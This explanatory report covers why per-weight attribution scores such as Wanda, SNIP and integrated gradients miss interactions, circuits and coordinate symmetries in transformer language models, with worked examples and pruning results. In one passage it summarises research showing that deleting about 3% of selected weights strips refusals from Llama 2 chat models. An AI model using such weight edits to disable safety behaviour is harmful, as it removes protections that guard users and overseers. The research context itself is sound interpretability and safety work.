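# Why parameter-level attribution misses circuits and groups of neurons in transformer language models

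## How a transformer computes, and what it means to score a single weight

Parameter-level attribution is a family of methods for locating behaviour inside a neural network. A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. These methods score each weight by how much it contributes to a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or solving a sum. Researchers rank the weights by score and treat the highest-ranked ones as the location of the behaviour. To measure the importance of a set of weights, they add up the individual scores.

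With a reliable list of this kind, developers could freeze the weights behind a model's refusals while they retrain it for another job, or delete the weights behind a fault. The objection to scoring single weights is that behaviour depends on groups of neurons and on circuits of connected parts, and that neurons in different layers do different jobs whose effects are not additive. To judge this objection, we need to know what a weight does while a model runs.

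### From token to prediction

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, which takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions.

The model first replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each of which has an attention stage followed by an MLP stage (short for multilayer perceptron). Neither stage overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it on, so that after layer $i$ the total is

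$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention stage and $m^{(i)}$ that of the MLP stage. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate: a layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by some of its weights, and "writes" by adding its result back in.

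Attention moves information between tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in every layer. Each head compares a vector computed from the current token (the query) with vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens (the keys), and turns the matches into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes another set of vectors (the values) in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run independently and that their outputs add together.

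The MLP stage, which contains the neurons, works on one token position at a time. In the older design, a neuron has one vector of reading weights and one of writing weights. The model multiplies the stream by the reading weights, entry by entry, sums the products, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its writing weights by the activation and adds the resulting vector to the stream.

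Llama uses a gated version, SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed along with several relatives. A gated neuron $u$ has two reading vectors, $g_u$ and $v_u$, and one writing vector $w_u$:

$$h_u = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot v_u), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u h_u\, w_u$$

Here $x$ is the (normalised) residual stream, $h_u$ is the activation, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ grows. The activation is a product of two sums, so the effect of a weight in $g_u$ on the output depends on the sum that all the weights in $v_u$ produce for the same token. Shazeer offered no explanation of why the design works and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

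After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A final step converts logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out as one term for every attention head, one for every MLP layer and one for the original token, and the MLP terms split further into one per neuron. (The model rescales the stream just before this step, so the split is exact only if one holds the rescaling factor fixed.)

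The outputs of the model's parts add up within a single run, but the effects of changing those parts need not. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why. If we add a vector to the stream at layer 10, every later layer receives a different input. Because of the non-linear functions inside the MLPs and the rescaling between stages, the later outputs then change in ways that no simple function of the added vector predicts.

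Neurons, attention heads and circuits differ greatly in size. One gated neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has three vectors of 4,096 weights each, or 12,288 weights. The model has 14,336 neurons in each layer and 458,752 in total, which together hold about 5.6 billion of its weights. An attention head has roughly a million weights of its own and shares another million with three other heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a circuit of about 200 neurons in this model, containing up to 2.5 million weights, that accounts almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard test.

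### Four scores

An attribution score is a number representing how much one part of a model contributed to an output or a behaviour. The simplest score for a weight is its magnitude, $|w|$, so larger weights count as more important.

Magnitude takes no account of what the weight multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, correct for this with a score they named Wanda. For the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a weight matrix,

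$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over all the tokens of some sample text, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The correction matters in language models because a few entries of their internal vectors run about a hundred times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of those entries can move the output more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also show how Wanda relates to a costlier score from an earlier method, SparseGPT. One arrives at Wanda by keeping only the diagonal of a matrix whose other entries record how far pairs of inputs rise and fall together. The simplification makes the score cheap, and it discards exactly the information about how two weights combine.

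Wanda stops at the output of the weight's own matrix. SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, introduced, goes all the way to the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Lee and colleagues imagine an on-off switch on every connection. The quantity they want is the change in loss when one switch goes off and everything else stays as it was. Measuring it directly takes a separate run for every weight, which is hopeless for a large network, so they take the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, and one forward and one backward pass give that for all the weights at once. As *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out, the derivative comes to

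$$\left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

the size of the weight times the gradient. In effect SNIP measures the slope of the loss at the weight's present value and extends it in a straight line to zero. (Lee and colleagues also divide by the total over all weights, which leaves the ranking as it was.)

To illustrate the three scores, suppose two weights, A = −0.5 and B = 0.1, feed the same output. Over four tokens of sample text, A multiplies the inputs 2, 0, −1 and 2, which have a norm of 3, and B multiplies the inputs 20, 10, −20 and 0, which have a norm of 30. The gradient of the loss is 0.04 for A and 0.1 for B.

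| Score | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wanda | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| SNIP, before division by the total | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

Magnitude and SNIP rank A first, and Wanda ranks B first. By the straight-line estimate, deleting A raises the loss by 0.02 and deleting B lowers it by 0.01, but SNIP's score keeps only the size of the change. Lee and colleagues deliberately dropped the sign because they wanted to find every connection with influence, good or bad.

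A straight line can mislead badly where the network saturates. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, discuss a case of this sort: a network doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. At an input of 1 the output sits on the cap, the slope is zero, and any score built on the slope at that point comes out as zero, although the output plainly depends on the input. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the slope along the whole way from a neutral starting point $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

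$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the capped network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 1, which is correct. The formula is written for inputs, but the same method works for internal parts of the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend it to neurons, and define the score of a set of neurons in a layer as the sum of the individual neurons' scores. We can also apply it to a weight by moving the weight from zero to its trained value. If every other weight stays fixed, the integral gives exactly the change that SNIP estimates.

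Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. This holds only for the full set of inputs, so the scores of three inputs need not add up to the change in output from removing those three. The way the method divides the total among the inputs also depends on assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the proofs that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, and notes that every such proof fixes the path and the class of allowed methods in advance.

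### From pruning to locating behaviours

Wanda and SNIP were developed to prune networks, not to explain them. Pruning deletes weights to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Lee and colleagues used SNIP to prune image classifiers before training. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of trained language models and measured the resulting accuracy. The average accuracy of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, and to 46.9% when they pruned by magnitude. The 65-billion-weight version fell only from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda.

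Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used the same scores to find weights specific to refusing harmful requests. They computed the scores once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high only on the refusals. (The paper uses "neurons" for these single matrix entries, which this report calls weights.) Deleting about 3% of the weights of Llama 2 chat models raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) isolates weights for mathematical reasoning in a similar way. Deleting them removes the skill, and scaling them up by a small factor improves scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 4 to 17%. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, "reinterpret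 Wanda as a parameter attribution tool" and cut the unsafe answers of a Mistral model from 22.8% to about 1%.

These successes are real, and any case against parameter-level attribution has to account for them. A set of weights chosen by their individual scores can have a large and fairly specific effect. But locating a behaviour requires more of the scores than pruning does, because researchers report the top of the ranking as the finding. Someone who prunes a model removes the weights at the bottom, and needs only that those weights are jointly dispensable. The order at the very top makes no difference to pruning, because nobody deletes those weights.

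The results of Si and colleagues also hint that separate scores become less accurate as other weights are removed. When they pruned 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass, the model's usefulness rating fell from 8.07 to 2.70. When they pruned one component at a time and chose each cut based on the earlier ones, the rating stayed at about 7. The two procedures also differ in where they cut, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

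### Groups, circuits and ablation

The alternative units need definitions too. A neuron group is several neurons that carry a behaviour together; some papers say "ensemble". One reason to expect groups is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A circuit is more specific. It is a connected subset of a model's parts, with the links between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues treat it as a graph whose nodes are neurons at particular token positions and whose links carry influence from one node to another. (A neuron that matters at two positions counts twice, which is why 2.5 million weights was an upper figure for their grammar circuit.)

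Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation or its weights and seeing what changes. Setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as setting its 4,096 writing weights to zero, so experiments on neurons are also experiments on blocks of weights. There are three common replacements for an activation.

- Zero ablation puts in a zero. It is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to count as a part's neutral state.
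- Mean ablation puts in the part's average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the part has on a different input, often one that differs from the original in a single respect.

Less often, researchers add random noise, or search for the constant that least harms the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation, unlike zero ablation, remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all the inputs are English sentences of one pattern, these methods leave the model's general handling of English intact and isolate the effect of the one thing that differs.

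The choice of replacement can decide the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a circuit and replaced everything else in the model. The share of predictions that survived varied by thirty points depending on the kind of replacement. Zeros gave the highest share, for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Most of what a model writes to the stream at a given position works against the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing the rest of the model removes that opposition.

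Ablation measures a part's total effect on the output, including the changes it causes in later layers. The part's direct effect is only what it adds straight to the logits. For a neuron, we can calculate this from a single run. If the neuron's activation is 2 and the dot product of its writing vector with the unembedding vector for "Paris" is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the logit for "Paris" (again with the final rescaling fixed).

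In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of ablating each layer of a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. In most layers the two measures correlated poorly, and for most prompts the direct effect was larger. This is surprising because ablating a part removes its direct contribution and may also break later parts that rely on it, which would make the total effect larger. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later layers offset part of the damage. A single part can therefore have at least two importance scores, depending on which effect is measured, even before scores are added together.

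Faithfulness is the usual test of a circuit: ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. A much-studied example uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the model should continue with "Mary". The measure $m$ is the gap between the logits for the two names. Arora and colleagues, who use the same kind of measure for their verbs, define

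$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

with $m(C)$ the gap when only the circuit runs normally, $m(M)$ the gap in the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ the gap when every node is ablated. With invented values of 3.3, 4.0 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The original study of the John-and-Mary circuit did not subtract the fully ablated value, and its formula would give 82.5% on the same numbers. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found no two that ablated in quite the same way, so faithfulness figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

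### Three claims in one argument

The argument against parameter-level attribution bundles together three claims that can be true or false independently.

The additivity claim is that the scores of single weights do not add up to the effect of the set. An account is additive if the effect of a set equals the sum of the effects of its members, and any difference between the two is the interaction. The two invented weights from earlier, A and B, interact. Their Wanda scores sum to 4.5, but deleting both changes the output by only about 2.3, less than deleting B alone, because they partly cancel each other on the sample text. Experiments that ablate parts singly and then jointly bear on this claim, as do mathematical arguments. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports such an experiment. It ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to find backup heads, which take over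 when others are missing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking by single ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, and a ranking that accounts for joint ablation scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

The unit claim is that groups and circuits, rather than single weights or neurons, produce a model's behaviour. A single weight or neuron whose removal wrecked a behaviour would be a counterexample. The claim could hold even if individual effects added exactly, since a behaviour might be the sum of two hundred small contributions. Arora and colleagues found their grammar circuit by scoring neurons one at a time and keeping those with the highest scores. Their result favours the neuron over the weight as a unit and, if anything, suggests that separate scores can be useful. Evidence on the claim comes from case studies of factual recall, circuit searches,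 studies of single neurons, and methods that split the weights into parts that act together.

Tests of reproducibility provide less direct evidence on both claims. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked whether methods for finding "safety regions" return the same region when the sample text changes, and found only low to moderate overlap. If the ranking changes with the sample, the top-ranked parameters are poor candidates for where a behaviour is located. But overlap was limited both for methods that score individual weights and for one that scores whole neurons, so the instability cannot be attributed to using weights as the unit.

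The claim about layers is that neurons early and late in a model have different roles, so equal scores in layer 3 and layer 30 do not mean equal importance for the behaviour. The main evidence comes from observing what neurons do at each depth, but the way researchers use the scores also supports the claim. Sun and colleagues compare Wanda scores only among weights that feed the same output, because pruning works better that way. Si and colleagues, who need to compare whole components, state that raw scores are not comparable across layers and first rescale them within each component. Rescaling puts the scores on a common range, but it cannot establish that high scores in early and late layers measure the same kind of contribution.

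## Mathematical arguments: what a sum of separate scores cannot express

The additivity claim is about the effect of deleting several weights together. This effect is exactly defined, so we can derive what a sum of separate scores leaves out.

### The cross terms

Suppose we delete a set $S$ of weights from a trained model. Write $g_i$ for the slope of the loss with respect to weight $w_i$, and $H_{ij}$ for the rate at which that slope changes as weight $w_j$ moves. (Mathematicians call the table of all the $H_{ij}$ the Hessian.) A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slopes and curvature, gives the change in the loss:

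$$\Delta L(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} g_i w_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} H_{ii} w_i^2 \;+ \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i<j}} H_{ij}\, w_i w_j$$

SNIP scores a weight by the size of its term in the first sum. The second sum contains each weight's own curvature, which a separate score can also include, as in Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989. The third sum has a term for every pair of deleted weights. To this order of approximation, it is the interaction between weights, and no score for one weight alone can include it. Splitting each cross term between its two weights would make a weight's score depend on which other weights are deleted with it.

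Deleting 1,000 weights adds 499,500 cross terms, one for each pair of weights. Most may be tiny, and positive and negative ones may cancel. If their signs were random, their total would be about 700 times the size of a typical term, and the sum of the scores might still be roughly accurate. But if most have the same sign, the cross terms can far outweigh all the other terms.

Computing every entry of the Hessian is infeasible for a large model. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993), a successor to Optimal Brain Damage, used the inverse of the whole Hessian to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is already impractical for a model with a few million parameters. With eight billion weights, the Hessian has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

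Wanda and SparseGPT therefore work on one matrix at a time, and ask only how much its output changes. In this smaller problem the expansion is exact. For a set of deleted weights that feed the same output, the squared change over the sample text is

$$\sum_{j \in S} W_j^2 \lVert X_j \rVert^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{\substack{j,k \in S \\ j<k}} W_j W_k \,(X_j \cdot X_k)$$

The first sum contains the squared Wanda scores, and the second is the part that Wanda discards. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how pruning methods choose which weights to delete by keeping the first sum small. For the weights A and B of the earlier example, the squared scores are 2.25 and 9, which add to 11.25. The dot product of their inputs is 60, so the cross term is $2 \times (-0.5) \times 0.1 \times 60 = -6$. The true squared change is 5.25, less than half the sum of the squared scores. Gu and colleagues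 add that choosing the best set of weights to delete is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

### Two neurons, three arrangements

A small example shows how different scores handle interactions. Two neurons have activations $a = b = 1$, and removing a neuron sets its activation to 0. In the redundant arrangement, the output is $\min(1, a+b)$, so either neuron alone is enough to produce an output of 1. In the conjunctive arrangement, the output is $ab$, so both neurons are necessary. In the additive arrangement, the output is $(a+b)/2$. In all three, the output is 1 with both neurons active and 0 with neither.

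| Score for each neuron | Redundant | Conjunctive | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when it alone is removed | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **For the pair** | | | |
| Drop in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction index | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The effects of ablating each neuron alone add up to 0 in the redundant case and 2 in the conjunctive case, but ablating both together has an effect of 1 in either case. The zero scores are the more dangerous error, because two neurons with no influence would also score zero.

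Gradients give the same numbers here. In the conjunctive case, the slope for $a$ is $b$, which is 1. A second-order expansion correctly predicts the effect of removing both neurons as $-1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, where the $+1$ comes from the cross term. In the redundant case, $a + b = 2$ is well past the cap, where the function is flat. All slopes and curvatures are zero there, so the expansion predicts that removing both neurons has no effect. Cross terms measured at the trained weights can therefore miss an interaction completely if the function bends further away.

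Integrated gradients raises both activations together from 0 to 1 and averages the slope for $a$ along the path. In the redundant case, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. In the conjunctive case, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the average is also ½.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. One adds the neurons one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that a neuron makes when it joins. If $v(T)$ is the output with only the neurons in $T$ active, and $n$ is the number of neurons in the whole set $N$, the value for neuron $i$ is

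$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

In the redundant case, the first neuron to join raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. In the conjunctive case, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each neuron's value is ½ in both cases.

In both arrangements, the two neurons are interchangeable and the total is 1. Any method that gives interchangeable neurons equal scores and makes its scores add up to the total must therefore give each neuron ½. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off can remove either neuron in the conjunctive case, and must find and remove both in the redundant case.

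To separate them we need a number that belongs to the pair. The pairwise interaction index is

$$I(a,b) = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

which comes to $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for the redundant pair and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ for the conjunctive one. For two neurons, the index is also the effect of removing $a$ from the intact model minus the effect of restoring $a$ to a model in which both neurons are off.

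*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method for real models on the same contrast. It describes circuits as combinations of OR gates (redundant), AND gates (conjunctive) and ADDER gates. Most circuit searches start from a normal run and damage one connection after another, which finds all of an AND gate but at best part of an OR gate. Searches that start from a corrupted run and restore connections have the reverse weakness. Fast searches that estimate effects from gradients do worst, finding no part of an OR gate when they start from the normal run. Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only the damaging search finds it. They report that in language models, OR gates typically join backup routes for one function, while AND gates join routes for different functions that are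 all necessary.

Scores that involve no intervention have the same problem. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) measures how much a neuron's output alone reveals about the correct class of an image. Two identical neurons can both score high on this measure, although either could replace the other. If the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, each neuron alone can reveal nothing about the class, even though the pair determines it.

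In Amjad and colleagues' experiments on small image classifiers, neurons in later layers tended to score higher. When they ranked all the neurons of a network together and removed the lowest-scoring ones, accuracy fell faster than with random removal, because nearly all the removed neurons were general-purpose ones in the first layer. Within a single layer, the same score usually ranked neurons sensibly. They warn against comparing scores across layers and describe the problem as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a relation that holds within each group reverses in the pooled data.

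### The price of testing every combination

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of the neurons, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, which is feasible to evaluate. The 200 neurons of the grammar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B have about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, which is too many to evaluate.

Testing only pairs takes far fewer tests, 19,900 for those 200 neurons, but the model's full set of 458,752 neurons still has about 105 billion pairs. Testing pairs may also miss larger groups. If three neurons produce the output $\min(1, a+b+c)$, removing any one or two of them changes nothing.

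In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values and use larger units. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, did this for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts" (alternative MLP blocks), eight in each of 32 layers. They ranked the experts by estimated contribution to arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school-level word problems. Accuracy started at about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered it by 14%, removing one of the highest-ranked lowered it by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero.

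The ranking was informative, and it relied on averages over many combinations rather than on removing experts one at a time. But the scores did not show how far experts could replace one another. Dixit and colleagues learned that by removing experts in groups. In the first layer, for instance, they could remove all but one expert with little loss of performance, whereas removing that one reduced performance by 16%.

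### Single weights depend on the choice of coordinates

The objection so far applies to any unit, whether weight, neuron or expert. A second argument applies to weights in particular. Two models can compute exactly the same function with different weights, and the scores of their weights then differ too.

The mixing between an attention head's value and output matrices is linear, so we can rotate all the value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing what the head writes.

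Suppose the value vector has two entries. For some token it is $v = (2, 0)$, and the output weights for one entry of the stream are $w = (1, 0)$, so the head adds 2 to that entry. Now rotate by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v' = Rv \approx (1.41,\ 1.41), \qquad w' = wR^{\top} \approx (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

The head still adds $1 + 1 = 2$, but on this token the Wanda scores of the two output weights have changed from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. SNIP's scores change in the same proportion, since the gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the value entry it multiplies. Deleting the first weight now removes half of the head's contribution, whereas before the rotation it removed all of it.

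A rotation can change even the total of the scores. Here, the squared scores sum to 4 before the rotation and to 2 after it. Deleting both weights produces a squared change of 4 either way, so after the rotation the cross term accounts for the remaining 2. Gu and colleagues state that rotations preserve the total importance of a layer. Under their formula, this is true when the rotation acts on a matrix's outputs, but not in this example, where it acts on the inputs of the output matrix.

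Real heads have a lot of this freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) works out which changes to the weights leave an attention layer's function intact. For the value and output matrices, any invertible matrix can replace the rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, where value vectors have 128 entries, that gives 16,384 free numbers. Heads that share a value matrix must also share the change (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). Queries and keys have much less freedom in models like Llama, which rotate them by an angle that depends on the token's position. For them, only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of entries leave the function intact, which gives 128 free numbers.

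Rescaling a model's weights can change the scores some methods assign, even when the model's predictions stay the same. If we multiply a head's query weights by $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$, the attention proportions stay the same, but the gradients for the queries shrink by a factor of $c$ and those for the keys grow by a factor of $c$. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved that such rescalings can produce any ordering of the heads when they are ranked by raw gradient size. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling left the predictions unchanged, but in the median test only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In the worst case, Kim pruned the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from each of two equivalent copies of a sentiment classifier. The two sets of pruned heads differed by four heads, and one pruned copy scored 94.84% while the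 other scored 50.92%, close to chance.

Kim chose those rescalings to expose the problem. The public models in the study needed corrections by factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 to balance their matrices. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, as SNIP does, also cancels the scale factor, but it does not cancel a rotation, as the 45-degree example shows. When Kim removed whole heads and measured the effect on the output, the same three heads ranked highest in all 66 tests. Kim also constructed a score that no change of coordinates can alter, but it gives a single number for a product of two matrices, not one for each coordinate inside it.

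### Rotating the residual stream, and why neurons survive

Ashkboos and colleagues found a way to change almost every weight in a model without changing its output. They rotate the token embeddings and everything that attention heads and MLPs write to the residual stream, then build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding matrix. This gives the stream new coordinates at every layer.

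The only operation left to check is the rescaling between stages. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by a measure of its length, and a rotation does not change length. This argument requires first moving RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the neighbouring matrices. Older models use LayerNorm, which begins by subtracting the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by building the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

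The compression method SliceGPT rotates the coordinates of the residual stream to align with the directions in which the stream varies most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99% of the model's performance on standard tasks. In the original coordinates, deleting one of these directions would mean slightly changing nearly every weight in the matrices that read from and write to the stream, so the cut cannot be described by listing individual weights.

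Gu and colleagues searched instead for rotations that concentrate importance in as few weights as possible, then pruned. On the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, deleting two of every four weights with SparseGPT raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 8.1 points in the original coordinates and by 3.4 after the rotations. The unpruned function and the number of deleted weights were the same in both cases. Which weights seem dispensable therefore depends on the coordinates, but separate scores work better when the coordinates are well chosen.

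Rotating the residual stream changes nearly all of a neuron's 12,288 weights but not what the neuron computes. Its activation depends on dot products between the stream and its reading vectors, and these products stay the same when both are rotated together. The neuron therefore has the same activation on every token and writes the same vector, expressed in the new coordinates.

We also cannot rotate the neurons among themselves, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. For example, the non-linear function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get $(1, -1)$ instead. *GaugeQuant* notes that in real models a rotation of the value vectors can be absorbed entirely into the weights, unlike a rotation of the MLP's hidden activations.

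Neurons can still be changed in some ways without affecting what the model computes. Reordering them only changes their labels. In a gated neuron, doubling the reading vector $v_u$ and halving the writing vector $w_u$ leaves what the neuron writes to the stream unchanged, so the size of its weights is partly arbitrary. Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between weight size and Shapley value in a digit classifier with about 50 hidden neurons. When they penalised large weights during training, the correlation was high, possibly because the penalty drives inessential weights towards zero.

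The symmetry argument therefore supports half of the unit claim, because it gives a reason to prefer neurons and heads to single weights but no reason to prefer groups of neurons to single neurons.

The rotation argument also has a practical limit. All rotated copies of a model compute the same function, but training produces only one of them, and its coordinates are not random. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's internal vectors to remove their few outsized entries before storing the model in 4-bit numbers, which would not help if the trained coordinates were like any others. In some models, removing a single weight does enormous damage. Rotating the residual stream could spread that weight's role over thousands of others, so its importance is a property of the stored model, not of the function the model computes. Even so, this property may be all that matters to someone who wants to edit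 or protect the stored model.

### An impossibility theorem for scores that add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about what one can infer from scores. It covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the whole change from the baseline) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs.

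Suppose we want to know how the output responds to small changes in one feature, and we have two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". A test looks at the scores and picks one. Its specificity is the worst-case probability of picking the first answer when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the worst-case probability of picking the second when the second is true. The theorem states that

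$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip that ignores the scores achieves exactly 1, so no test based on them can guarantee anything better.

An example with a single feature shows why. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its actual value 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, one model's output climbs steadily from 0 to 0.5, while another's climbs from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then drops to 0.5. Completeness fixes the score at 0.5 for both, although near the actual value one output is rising and the other is falling. The general proof extends this to many features. Whatever the function does near the actual input, it can be changed farther away to produce any chosen score.

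This is possible when the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood in question and the class of possible models contains the bent functions. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

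The theorem has several exceptions. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly, and for sufficiently tiny changes the gradient is reliable. One can also detect sensitivities by running the model many times, though the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a 5% change in value, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The theorem also does not cover methods that learn a ranking by directly optimising the task of interest, as *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) argues for its own method.

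The theorem limits parameter-level attribution less than its name suggests. It concerns input features, and although we can treat a layer's activations as inputs to the layers above, applying it to weights would require a separate argument that the loss can vary freely enough as a function of the weights. The theorem does not cover magnitude, Wanda or SNIP, because they are not complete. It also concerns small changes near the current value, such as scaling a neuron up slightly, whereas ablation moves a part all the way to the baseline.

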